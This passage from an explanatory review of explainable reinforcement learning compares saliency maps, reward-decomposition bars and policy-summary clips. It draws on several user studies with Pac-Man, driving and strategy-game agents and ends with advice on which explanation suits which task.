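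Saliency maps did worse in a more recent comparison. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people which of four goals a Pac-Man agent was pursuing: eating dots, eating power pellets and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants were right 22.5% of the time with a SARFA map of one state, slightly below the 25% expected by chance, and 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent acting in a similar state during training. For every goal, the most common answer given with the map was wrong. The question favours video because an agent's goal shows in what it does over time, but participants did no better than chance with the maps even though they had passed a check that they understood them.

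### Reward bars as another local explanation

*Reward decomposition* shows what an agent expects to gain from a decision instead of what it looked at. The designer splits the reward into types and trains the agent to predict each one separately, so that

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a),$$

where $Q_c$ is the expected future reward of type $c$. At the junction, the value of 900 for going right might consist of 500 from edible ghosts, 350 from regular pellets, 100 from power pellets and −50 from the risk of being caught. A viewer sees these numbers as bars.

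*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested bars and saliency maps on 124 people with no AI training. Four groups got maps, bars, both or neither. Participants watched an agent in a simple strategy game choose which of several objects to attack. They predicted each of 14 decisions, seeing any explanation only afterwards, and at the end described how the agent made its choices. The maps came from meaningful changes to the game, such as removing a tank or turning an enemy into a friend. These changes are closer than blurring to the tests that Atrey and colleagues recommend.

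People who saw both saliency maps and bars gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither ($p=0.005$). This difference accounts for about 12% of the variation in those two groups' scores. Across all four groups, seeing bars accounts for about 5% of the variation ($p=0.012$) and seeing maps for about 2% ($p=0.086$). Eight people noticed that the agent was irrationally averse to harming its own side, and all eight had seen the bars. If the bars had made no difference, the chance that all eight had seen them would be about 1 in 256.

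More information did not always help people predict the agent. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Time also ran out 17 times in the group with both explanations, compared with a total of ten times in the other three groups.

Septon and colleagues, in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, repeated the design of Huber and colleagues' study with reward-decomposition bars in place of saliency maps. Participants judged which rewards mattered more to each agent. The analysis included 127 people for a driving task and 159 for Pac-Man. The groups with bars saw still images and the others saw video clips, because bars are hard to read in a moving video.

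Bars led to significantly more correct answers in both tasks ($p<0.02$ for driving, $p<0.001$ for Pac-Man). Choosing important states helped only in Pac-Man, and only when there were no bars ($p=0.002$). Overall, combining important states with bars was no better than showing bars with randomly chosen states, though it may have helped when two preferences were close. For a driving agent that valued speed only slightly more than changing lanes, people were right 55% of the time with both, 44% with bars and random states, and 26% with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars, which come close to displaying the answer. Participants did much better with bars than with HIGHLIGHTS clips, but were no more confident or satisfied.

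### Matching the explanation to the task

Well-chosen clips are the best starting point for someone choosing between agents or trying to understand an agent's goals, and there is little evidence that adding saliency maps helps. Reward bars are better for showing how the agent weighs one reward against another, but the developer has to train the agent to produce them. Saliency maps are most useful for checking whether an agent relies on something it shouldn't, such as hint pixels or the score display, so they suit developers more than ordinary users.

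Combining summaries with saliency maps makes sense when a viewer notices something odd in a clip and wants to know the cause. Huber and colleagues suggest showing the summary first and adding maps only on request, with text to help people interpret them. This would also avoid the overload in Anderson and colleagues' study. A developer who saw Pac-Man turn right at the junction could pause the clip, ask for a map, then remove the ghost and run the agent again from the same state. Removing the ghost requires a simulator that can change the game, like the one Atrey and colleagues used. With only a recording, the developer would have to edit the pixels, and might show the network a screen that could never occur in play.
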